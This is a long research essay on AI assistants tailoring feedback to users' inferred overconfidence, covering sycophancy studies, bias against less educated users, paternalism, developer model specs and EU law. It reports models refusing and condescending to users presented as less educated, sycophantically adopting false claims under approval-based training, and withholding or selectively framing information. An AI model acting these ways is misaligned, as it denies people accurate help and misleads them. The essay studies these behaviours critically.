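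In Liu and colleagues' study, the larger models intervened on 93.4% of turns when they should have intervened on 58.3%, which is 1.6 times as often as appropriate. These figures don't support the paper's claim that current models intervene 6 to 10 times more than is appropriate. The models were off by a factor of six only in how often they stayed silent, which was on 6.6% of turns instead of 41.7%.

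The test's answer key is also open to question, because no real students took part. GPT-5.1 planned each lesson and wrote both sides of the conversation, and the models got a point for choosing the move GPT-5.1 had planned. Two experts checked 30 conversations and agreed that the conversations followed the plans, but that doesn't show the plans were good teaching. The overconfident students were also rather easy to spot, since GPT-5.1 had instructions to make them use words like "obviously". A model that did well on this test might still misread a real person who writes that way.

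A general assistant has to reply when someone sends it a message, but it can limit its reply to what the work needs. In the A/B tester's case, it should mention the daily checks because they affect whether the summary is true. It has much less reason to add a paragraph about keeping an open mind.

### Testing the tailoring itself

None of the studies described here compared feedback tailored to a person's inferred overconfidence with equally good feedback given to everyone. In such a comparison, the same model would check everyone's work and give everyone the same correction. The assistant would also adjust its replies to how overconfident each person in one randomly chosen group seemed. In a second group, it would make the same kinds of adjustment, but use an estimate made for someone else. If both groups did equally well, the estimates would be adding nothing. The MisconceptDialogue experiment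 did something similar when it gave some tutors a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers would then have to test people later, without the assistant, and ask how sure they were of each answer. If tailoring improved learning by 0.1 standard deviations, they would also need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

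## How current models treat confident and less expert users

Language models already respond differently depending on how people present themselves, although nobody designed most of these differences. If the A/B tester had written "I'm not sure the new page wins" instead of saying they were certain, the same model might have been more likely to question the result. Several recent experiments have tested whether confident users get more *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy.

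### The same false claim in different words

Researchers isolate the effect of confidence by keeping a false claim the same and changing the words around it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with 14 open-weight models and about 42,600 factual questions. The models answered each question first without a suggestion from the user, then with a right or wrong one phrased in 21 different ways.

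"I am very sure that the answer is X" persuaded the models more than "I am not very sure that the answer is X", which was the least persuasive wording whether the user was right or wrong. For the Llama 3 and Mistral models, confidence made more difference when the user was right. The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when the suggestion was wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, since a model asked what "we" think may just be reporting the user's opinion.

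The models also changed their answers more often on hard questions. Among science and technology questions they had answered correctly alone, a wrong suggestion changed 11% of answers to the easiest questions and 47% of answers to the hardest. Some of these changes may reflect uncertainty rather than deference. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that a Mistral model changed its answer after pushback on 19.8% of economics questions, but on only 13.5% of those where it had shown no uncertainty. For a Qwen model answering medical diagnosis questions, leaving out those where it had shown uncertainty lowered the rate only from 52.3% to 48.9%.

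On questions without a clear answer, a user's conviction seems to matter less than whether they express an opinion at all. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when asked a question, but sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the other wordings.

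Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. But most of the rise came from changing a plain statement to "I believe", which, if anything, sounds less certain. Going from "I believe" to "I am convinced" added only about an eighth as much. The models may have been responding mainly to whether the opinion was the user's own.

### Are newer models harder to sway?

GPT-4o was clearly more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 in that study. *PARROT* (2025) found that GPT-4, an older model, often adopted false claims and then defended them with more certainty. Seo and colleagues also found that larger models resisted wrong suggestions better than smaller ones. But the newest models differ a lot from each other, and resisting users isn't always a sign of good judgement.

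Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, half of the user's suggestions corrected the model's mistake and half contradicted its right answer. A model that adopted every correct suggestion and no wrong ones would adopt 50% overall. Opus 5 adopted 21% and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Sonnet 5 must therefore have accepted at least 56% of the wrong suggestions, and Opus 5 must have rejected at least 58% of the correct ones.

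When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to be less sycophantic made models less responsive to these sources as well as to users. An assistant told not to give in to confident users might therefore also dismiss the A/B tester's valid explanation that they had fixed the end date in advance.

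All of this concerns factual claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overpraising people's work, so a model that resists false claims could still praise a bad summary too much.

### Claimed credentials

Saying "I am an expert in this area" made almost no difference in Seo and colleagues' experiment. Average accuracy varied by at most two percentage points between users who claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise and none. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found something similar in older models, which agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Each model's rate changed by at most 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced.

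Medical credentials had more effect. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, gave five open-weight models 500 medical questions, each with a false claim that a doctor had checked. The user was supposedly a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician. Some users made the claim in their first message. Others challenged the model after it had answered correctly. These are the percentages of replies that accepted the false claim:

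| Claimed role | Claim in the first message | Challenge after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that a physician's challenge had 2.62 times the odds of success of a layperson's. The models weren't simply weighing expertise, though, because students had more influence than nurses. The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek's rate rose from 9.8% for laypeople to 20.8% for physicians, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 0.5% or below. (GPT-OSS-120B also judged everyone's answers, including its own, but its judgements agreed closely with human ones.)

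The models accepted 8.7% of challenges to their answers that offered no evidence and 5.7% of those that cited several invented sources. However, citing invented sources in a first message made the models slightly more likely to agree. Their written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources more carefully once they had an answer of their own to compare them with.

The medical experiment may have found a larger effect because its users named a particular profession and often argued back. An opening like "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" also sounds confident, so the credential may not account for the whole effect. *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models on ten kinds of misinformation and also found weaker corrections for users who claimed to be experts or seemed closed-minded. The models differed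 too, with Gemini 2.5 Pro having 74% lower odds of giving a strong correction than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Training on approval

How companies train assistants may partly explain this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Suppose the A/B tester were one of the people comparing answers, and had to choose between one that polishes the summary and congratulates them and one that warns them about the daily checks. If they already had doubts, they might welcome the warning. If they were certain, they would probably think the warning was wrong and prefer the other answer, especially if they knew too little about stopping rules to see the problem. Preferences like theirs may therefore teach the assistant not to correct the people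 who most need it.

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect. The usual training method penalises the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. If every agreeing answer scores Δ points higher than every correcting one, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by

e^(Δ/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With invented values of Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds rise about sevenfold. An assistant that originally agreed with 10% of confident mistakes would end up agreeing with 45%. Dubois and colleagues cite a formal result that works in much the same way, in which training amplifies sycophancy when endorsing users' beliefs goes together with higher predicted scores.

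Rewarding a friendly manner can also cause problems. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared models before and after warmth training, using questions that included a user's wrong belief and questions that didn't. A company that trained an assistant to be gentler with underconfident users might make it less accurate for them.

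Shapira and colleagues think that explaining sycophancy as approval-seeking puts too much emphasis on the user. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases, so the models didn't seem to be agreeing to please whoever was reading. The models also followed wrong claims from experts and textbooks more often than wrong claims from users. On this view, sycophancy happens when models apply the useful habit of revising an answer in light of new information to information that doesn't justify a revision.

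However, the private grader doesn't rule out training as the cause, because training on approval could have taught the models to give users' claims too much weight whoever was reading. In both cases, the models were also told that only factual accuracy would count towards their score, which may have hidden some of the difference.

Shapira and colleagues have better evidence from changing the weights of two small models. They set to zero 1,000 weights (out of billions) that contributed strongly to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

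### What agreement does to people's certainty

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

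This agreement can make people surer of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people chatted briefly with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot, which was told to affirm one group's views, told to challenge another's, and given no instructions for the third. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

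*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made their views 2.68 points more extreme. The challenging one made views 2.28 points less extreme and lowered certainty. GPT-4o without instructions didn't make views significantly more extreme, so the experiment mainly shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to be agreeable.

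Rathje and colleagues call the result overconfidence, but greater certainty about gun control isn't necessarily overprecision, because there is no correct answer to score the opinion against. Their other finding is closer to overplacement. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Some of them may be above average, but a short political chat gave them no new evidence of it.

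Agreeable chatbots both validate people and give them one-sided facts, and the third experiment tested these separately. The facts were mostly responsible for more extreme and certain views, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same applies to feedback, a friendly tone would do the A/B tester little harm as long as the reply mentioned the daily checks. The tester might not appreciate being told about them, since people in these experiments saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and agreeable ones as unbiased.

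An ordinary assistant can also give one-sided evidence without being told to agree with the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with an assistant's help. Among the 105 people who used a default GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The researchers found that sycophancy made people less likely to discover the rule, because the assistant supplied examples that fitted their guesses and left out ones that would have contradicted them. Some of the rise in confidence could have come from practice, but practice wouldn't explain why fewer people found the rule.

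### Less accurate answers for less educated users

People who seem less educated can get worse answers even if they don't express an opinion. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on common misconceptions and one on school science. Each question followed a short biography of the user, and the biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin.

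On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for both groups, but GPT-4's didn't. Overall, accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It could answer the same questions for other users. Claude had apparently withheld information people needed because of a guess about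 their competence.

The models are now old, and the biographies were rather crude. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had a language model write most of the biographies and acknowledge that these caricatures may have exaggerated the differences. They suggest that approval-based training contributed to the problem, since people who know less about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes.

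### Biographies and real conversations

Later tests using real conversations found much smaller differences. Neplenbroek and colleagues found in a 2026 study that models were poor at inferring people's demographics from their chats. To test whether those chats affected later advice, they also added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of the conversations and compared three open-weight models' answers across demographic groups.

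No two groups got different answers to more than about 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Education was among the characteristics that mattered least. Individual conversations mattered far more, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Llama recommended higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about budgets or job searches. With Gemma, the salaries recommended to two users from the same group differed by an average of $1,494 if they had discussed the same topic and $1,678 if they hadn't. For users from different groups, the averages were $1,508 and $1,681. A different topic therefore added more than $170 to the average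 difference, compared with at most $14 for a different group.

However, groups differ in how often they discuss each topic. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore treat age groups differently without identifying anyone's age.

These results don't contradict the 2024 study, which differed in several ways. Its biographies told the model the user's background just before the question, whereas in a real chat the model may have to infer it from faint hints. The biographies also exaggerated people's backgrounds, and the two studies tested different generations of models. Most importantly, Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured whether answers were right, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured whether advice differed, so small differences in salary advice don't show that everyone would get equally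 accurate answers about science.

The biographies may be the more relevant test for an assistant with a memory. Someone's level of education might be hard to detect in their chats, but a stored note that they "left school at 16" would give the model that information with every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues raised this concern about ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024. A note that someone is "a beginner" or "tends to be overconfident" could have a similar effect, although neither study tested such a note.

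### Stereotypes in the user model

A model can also infer who a user is from stereotypes and keep that inference after the user has said something different. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using 14,000 conversations built from templates and three small open-weight models. Users began by stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, or by saying nothing about themselves. They then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of which are stereotypically linked to a particular group.

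The researchers trained probes on the opening messages to track how each model represented the user. When users had said nothing about their race, the probe for Gemma classed them as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, such as a liking for miso soup. If users asked what their race was, the models rarely named the stereotyped group, but the stereotype could still appear in other answers. For example, when a user whose conversation had stereotypically Asian content asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

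Stating one's identity did not always help. If a man mentioned stereotypically female hobbies, for example, a model could represent him as a woman. Across the combinations of stated gender and stereotype, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Here too, the probes may have been responding partly to the wording, so these percentages may overstate how often the models misrepresented users' gender. But Gemma also named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in its answers.

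The researchers then tried to correct the models' inferences about the user by *steering*, which means adding numbers derived from the probe to a model's activations while it writes. This worked well when users had stated their identity. The stated group became the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. Too much steering made the models answer with only the group's name.

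When users had said nothing about themselves, steering the models towards "no information" generally failed to remove the stereotype from their answers, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The A/B tester hasn't told the assistant how much they know about statistics, so if the assistant wrongly took them for a beginner, there would be no stated level to steer it towards.

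## Fairness, respect, honesty and privacy

If an assistant wrongly took the A/B tester for a beginner, it would give them a simpler or gentler reply than someone else with the same summary, and the tester might never find out. More accurate models would make this mistake rarer, but the question of whether an assistant should make such judgments at all would remain, because even a correct guess can be disrespectful or intrusive.

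### The argument from good teaching

The most natural case for tailoring compares the assistant to a good teacher:

1. Good teachers fit their feedback to what students know and how sure they are.
2. Errors that people don't notice harm them and others.
3. The same words don't inform everyone equally.
4. An assistant resembles a good teacher in the ways that make tailoring acceptable.
5. An assistant should therefore estimate what users know and how sure they are, and adjust its feedback when the two don't match.

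Good teachers adjust their feedback, but they have far more evidence than a paragraph. They have marked a student's work for months, and they can ask another question when they aren't sure. They still make plenty of mistakes. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements of their students' achievement and the students' test results. Those judgements were only of achievement, and to spot overconfidence a teacher would also have to judge how sure each student was.

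Teachers also have to answer for their judgements. Students know that the teacher is assessing them and can ask why they got a mark, and parents can complain to the school. The A/B tester asked for help with prose and may not know that anyone is assessing them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains that document, the company argues that fairness requires people to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is".

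A flaw in how a popular model gives feedback affects millions of people in the same direction, far more than the few classes a teacher reaches each year. But a model is easier to test. Researchers can send it the same essay a thousand times and change only the name at the top, which they could hardly do with a teacher. An assistant could therefore become more accountable than a teacher in some ways, but only if its developer allows such tests and acts on the results.

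The second premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. If the tester's company adopts a page that makes no difference, it wastes money, and the tester may lose their colleagues' trust. These risks are a reason to point out the daily checks, which the assistant can see in the message without judging the person. Knowing that the tester was overconfident would help only if an ordinary correction didn't work, and confident people usually correct their mistakes once they see the right answer.

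An assistant has more reason to adjust its feedback to a user's confidence when there is too much to correct. If a draft has thirty problems, the user may read about only five of them. The assistant then has some reason to start with serious errors in claims the user states as certain, because the user is least likely to check those again. This requires judging how sure each claim sounds, but not whether the user is an overconfident person.

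The third premise is also true, and giving everyone identically worded feedback can be unfair, since feedback written for experts favours experts. But this unfairness is a reason to fit the explanation to what people know, not to how sure they are.

So the argument supports inferring overconfidence only by comparing the assistant to a teacher, and that comparison is weak when the assistant has only one message to go on and the user hasn't asked for a teacher. The tester's request is more like one made to a colleague. A colleague who knew statistics would mention the daily checks before fixing the commas, and wouldn't need to judge the tester's character to do so.

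### Acting for the user's own good

An assistant that tries to lower someone's confidence is trying to improve them without being asked. When this involves interfering with how people find things out, for the sake of their own knowledge, philosophers call it *epistemic paternalism*. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 paper. His example was a trial judge, who can keep relevant evidence, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, from jurors because they might give it too much weight. Goldman thinks such control can be justified if it helps people reach the truth, though a lot depends on who exercises it.

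In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gives a stricter definition. A practice is paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to make them better informed or more accurate. Ahlstrom-Vij defends some of these practices on the grounds that people are too confident in their own judgement to accept help voluntarily. This argument is especially relevant here because a remedy for overconfidence that people have to ask for will miss those who need it most.

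This is the best reply to the charge of paternalism, but Ahlstrom-Vij also requires evidence making it highly likely that everyone subject to the interference ends up better off. Inferred overconfidence falls far short of that standard, since even under fairly generous assumptions half of the people an assistant flagged wouldn't be markedly overprecise.

Whether the bar applies depends on whether the assistant adds information or withholds it. Adding a sentence about the daily checks hardly interferes with the tester, who can ignore it and loses only a few seconds. But if the assistant holds back the polished summary until they rerun the test, it overrides their decision about their own work.

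Withholding information is worse when the user is less likely to notice it. The 0.04 is valid if the tester fixed the end date in advance, but an assistant that had decided the tester was overconfident might leave this out for fear that they would use it as an excuse. The tester would notice a missing summary and could get one elsewhere, but wouldn't know to ask about an exception they had never heard of.

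Every reply leaves something out, so an assistant can't avoid choosing what people learn, and defenders of tailoring could point to this. But the reasons for the choice matter. An assistant respects the tester's purpose if it leaves out the history of significance testing because it won't help with the summary, but not if it leaves out the exception because of what the tester might do with it.

Withholding answers is not always paternalistic. A student who chooses a tutor that gives hints instead of answers has agreed to it. Adding warnings can also go wrong, because the user may miss the important one among five paragraphs of them.

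### Whose word the assistant takes

If the tester replies, "I fixed the end date before we started," the assistant can't check the claim. It may accept the explanation and polish the summary if it has judged the tester to be an expert, but treat the same explanation as a rationalisation if it has judged them to be overconfident.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about cases like this. *Testimonial injustice* happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the speaker's group. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury won't believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence supports him.

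Fricker doesn't count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. If the assistant doubted the tester because they had just misdefined a p-value, it might be mistaken about the end date without treating anyone unjustly. But estimates of competence also draw on grammar, brevity and fluency, which vary with people's first language and schooling. An assistant can reproduce a prejudice from its training data without any ill will, and some models have given less accurate answers to users whose biographies described them as less educated.

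Prejudice can also make people too kind. In a 1998 experiment by Kent Harber, white students commented on a badly written essay that they believed was by a Black or a white student. Those who thought the writer was Black were more lenient about the content, but not about the grammar. Grammatical errors leave little room for discretion, so they softened the comments that called for judgement, which are often the ones a writer most needs.

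Dupree and Fiske (2019) found that white Democratic candidates for US president used fewer words associated with competence in campaign speeches to mostly minority audiences than in speeches to mostly white ones. White Republican candidates showed no significant difference. In follow-up experiments, white liberals also tended to present themselves as less competent to a Black partner. The speakers may well have meant to seem friendly. An assistant that adjusted its vocabulary based on a guess about who the user was could be patronising in the same way, even if the adjustment was meant to help.

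A reviewer can be considerate without softening criticism. Cohen, Steele and Ross reported in 1999 that Black students took the same criticism of their writing better when the reviewer explained that the standards were high and that the students could meet them.

The best reply to Fricker's worry is that an assistant won't give users equal credibility just by refusing to estimate it. Models respond to how people write even without instructions to do so, and auditors can inspect an explicit estimate more easily than an implicit one. Fricker's own remedy is for hearers to correct for their likely prejudices, which assumes that they still judge credibility.

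But an assistant would need to know the direction and size of its bias to correct for it, and when researchers tried to steer models away from stereotypes, some answers became more stereotyped. The assistant can accept what the tester wrote about the end date and say in the summary that the result depends on it, without having to decide how credible the tester is.

### Different emphasis, same verdict

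An assistant can honestly give two people with the same flawed test explanations of different lengths, but it should give them the same verdict. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a score out of five for a proof by "Mike" and then for the same proof by "Maria", where both scores must be the same. There seems to be no good reason for Maria's score to depend on how confident she is, either.

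Identical verdicts aren't enough, though. Suppose the assistant tells a confident user that daily checks would declare about one in five worthless pages a winner, and tells a nervous user that about four in five worthless pages would never be declared winners. Both statements are true and give the same rate, but they leave quite different impressions of how serious the problem is. OpenAI listed selective emphasis among the ways a model could steer people to pursue its own agenda. If the two users compared their replies, they should come away with the same view of the test.

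Adjusting for a user's confidence can also lead an assistant to exaggerate. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the new page is better, the tester is 99% sure, and the tester will end up halfway between the two figures. An honest "70%" would leave the tester at 84.5%. To bring them to 70%, the assistant would have to claim that the chance was only 41%. To bring a nervous user from 40% to 70%, it would have to claim that the chance was 100%.

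These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. An assistant that aimed to make people well calibrated would have a reason to mislead anyone who wasn't, and its misstatements would be largest for the people it thought were most miscalibrated. The misstatements would also stop working once users suspected that the assistant was distorting its numbers to influence them, because they would then have to discount its honest numbers too.

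The purpose of a piece of work can set the standard for judging it, and the user knows that purpose. "Is this any good?" can deserve a yes for a school project and a no for a medical journal. Someone who favours tailoring could cite this example to argue that verdicts depend on the person. But if the standard comes from the assistant's guess about the user's ability, "this is good" means "this is good for someone like you", and the user can't tell that this is what it means.

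Openness about personalisation would help. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), under OpenAI's current Model Spec, models should answer fully and correctly when users ask how they used context. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. That is a good standard, but a model may be unable to meet it, because a stereotype can affect its answers even if it doesn't mention the stereotype when asked. A model that replied "I didn't assume you were a beginner" could be honestly mistaken.

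### How people feel about inferences

The tester chose to share only a test result, and they may not realise that it can also reveal how competent or sure of themselves they are.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people foresee what a language model could infer from a piece of text. They showed 240 US adults four short comments each, all written by a language model. One of eight attributes, such as age, education or occupation, could be inferred from each comment. Participants recognised the attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants got all four right.

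Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. Removing the detail or making it vaguer worked better. In one comment, the phrase "driving them around" revealed that the writer was a taxi driver, and a participant changed it to giving people rides.

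The eight attributes did not include competence or confidence, and competence would probably be harder to hide than any of them. Someone can change "MBA" to "degree", as one participant successfully did, but to hide that they don't know what a p-value is, they would have to avoid asking. If people came to believe that an assistant kept a record of their basic questions, some might stop asking them, even though they have the most to gain from the answers.

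People don't necessarily mind such inferences, however. Of Wang and colleagues' participants, 28% weren't at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Those comments were about strangers, but Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used people's own conversations. They built a tool that read 18 regular users' ChatGPT histories and showed them what a model might conclude about their personality, habits, relationships and goals. The participants rated 215 of these inferences.

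On average, the 18 participants were comfortable with the inferences, at 4.0 out of 5, and more interested than upset. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 4.82 for those rated lowest on both. Even among the 166 inferences that participants considered accurate, they thought 23 weren't useful for the system to know.

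Some of the complaints would also apply to a note that a user "tends to be overconfident". One participant objected that the system had turned a single request into a lasting pattern, saying, "I only asked you one time." Another found that it had treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about them. Tailored feedback also changes how the assistant talks to the user. A third participant thought that this kind of change might be more intrusive than visible, advert-like recommendations, and said "that's when it gets creepy".

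People's comfort also depended on who used the inferences. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them and 2.34 when outside tools acted on them. The study didn't cover employers, but the tester might be happy for an assistant to think they are bad at statistics and very unhappy if their manager could read that.

The study had 18 participants, mostly young and familiar with AI, so it is better evidence of what people object to than of how many object. The participants were also willing to upload their chat histories, which more private people might refuse. They could see each inference and the messages behind it, and people might feel differently about a hidden inference that altered every reply.

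The company already has the user's messages, and a model can't answer a question without drawing some conclusions from it. The privacy objection to tailoring feedback is therefore weak when an estimate of overconfidence affects one reply and is then discarded. It is much stronger when the assistant stores the estimate, uses it on another subject or passes it on.

### What developers ask of their models

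OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that models shouldn't say what they think people want to hear. One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

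*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's warning against a model that optimises for immediate approval or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which risks paternalism. A model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. For the A/B tester, this seems to mean that the model should mention the daily checks, then polish the summary if the tester still wants it.

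The new rules on context are also relevant to tailoring. As Cornelißen describes them, models shouldn't use information about a person "merely because it is available", or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. They should separate what the user told them from what they inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Recording that someone is overconfident after one message would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

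They don't settle how much evidence a model needs before it may change its criticism based on a guess about competence. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and this would be a difficult case. An earlier update, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That may help the tester more than any rule about personalisation, because it concerns the claim. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

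Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It shouldn't flatter people or be condescending about their ability to handle information, and it should respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. As an example of adapting to the user, Anthropic notes that someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, unless they have said they want to improve.

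Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows it to choose what to emphasise and to frame things compassionately, but counts a false impression created by selective framing as deception. The two statements about the one-in-five error rate fall somewhere between permitted emphasis and deception, and Claude has to judge where. The constitution also warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect evidence, and the same caution would make sense for competence, which the warning doesn't cover.

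Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, the model's autonomy and finishing a task. Keeping people in control is a reason to let the tester make the final decision about the summary, but the ranking doesn't determine how bluntly a model should criticise the summary or whether it may first form an opinion of the person who wrote it. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

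### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers opinions about people as well as facts. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. A stored note that an identifiable user "tends to be overconfident" would also be personal data, even if it was wrong. Producing the note automatically would probably count as profiling, which the regulation defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance or behaviour.

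The company would therefore need a legal basis for making the note and would have to tell people about the processing. Users could ask for a copy and, depending on the circumstances, have the note corrected or deleted, or object to its use. But a judgement is awkward to correct. The court held that candidates couldn't use the right to correction to change their wrong answers after an exam, and a user and a company could easily disagree about whether "overconfident" is inaccurate. It is also unclear how anyone would exercise these rights over an estimate that exists only in a model's activations for a few seconds.

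Stricter rules apply to health and certain other sensitive information, and in 2022 the court ruled that they also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. Typing rhythm could therefore fall under these rules, since a motor impairment changes how people type. A system that inferred an impairment would be handling health data even if it was meant to assess competence.

The regulation also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. This might cover a promotion decision that depended on an automatic overconfidence score, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a blunter comment on a summary.

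The rules in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, depend more on where and why someone uses a system. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, universities or vocational training, including when the results steer what students do next. An adaptive tutor that a school used this way would probably count as high-risk. AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance is high-risk too. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks, but not if they profile people. A general assistant that comments on a report because its author asked isn't high-risk for that reason alone.

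Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which under the European Commission's guidelines includes how a person types but not what they write. A school therefore can't use AI to detect a student's frustration from their keystrokes, but the ban doesn't prevent it from inferring that a student feels sure because they wrote "I'm certain".

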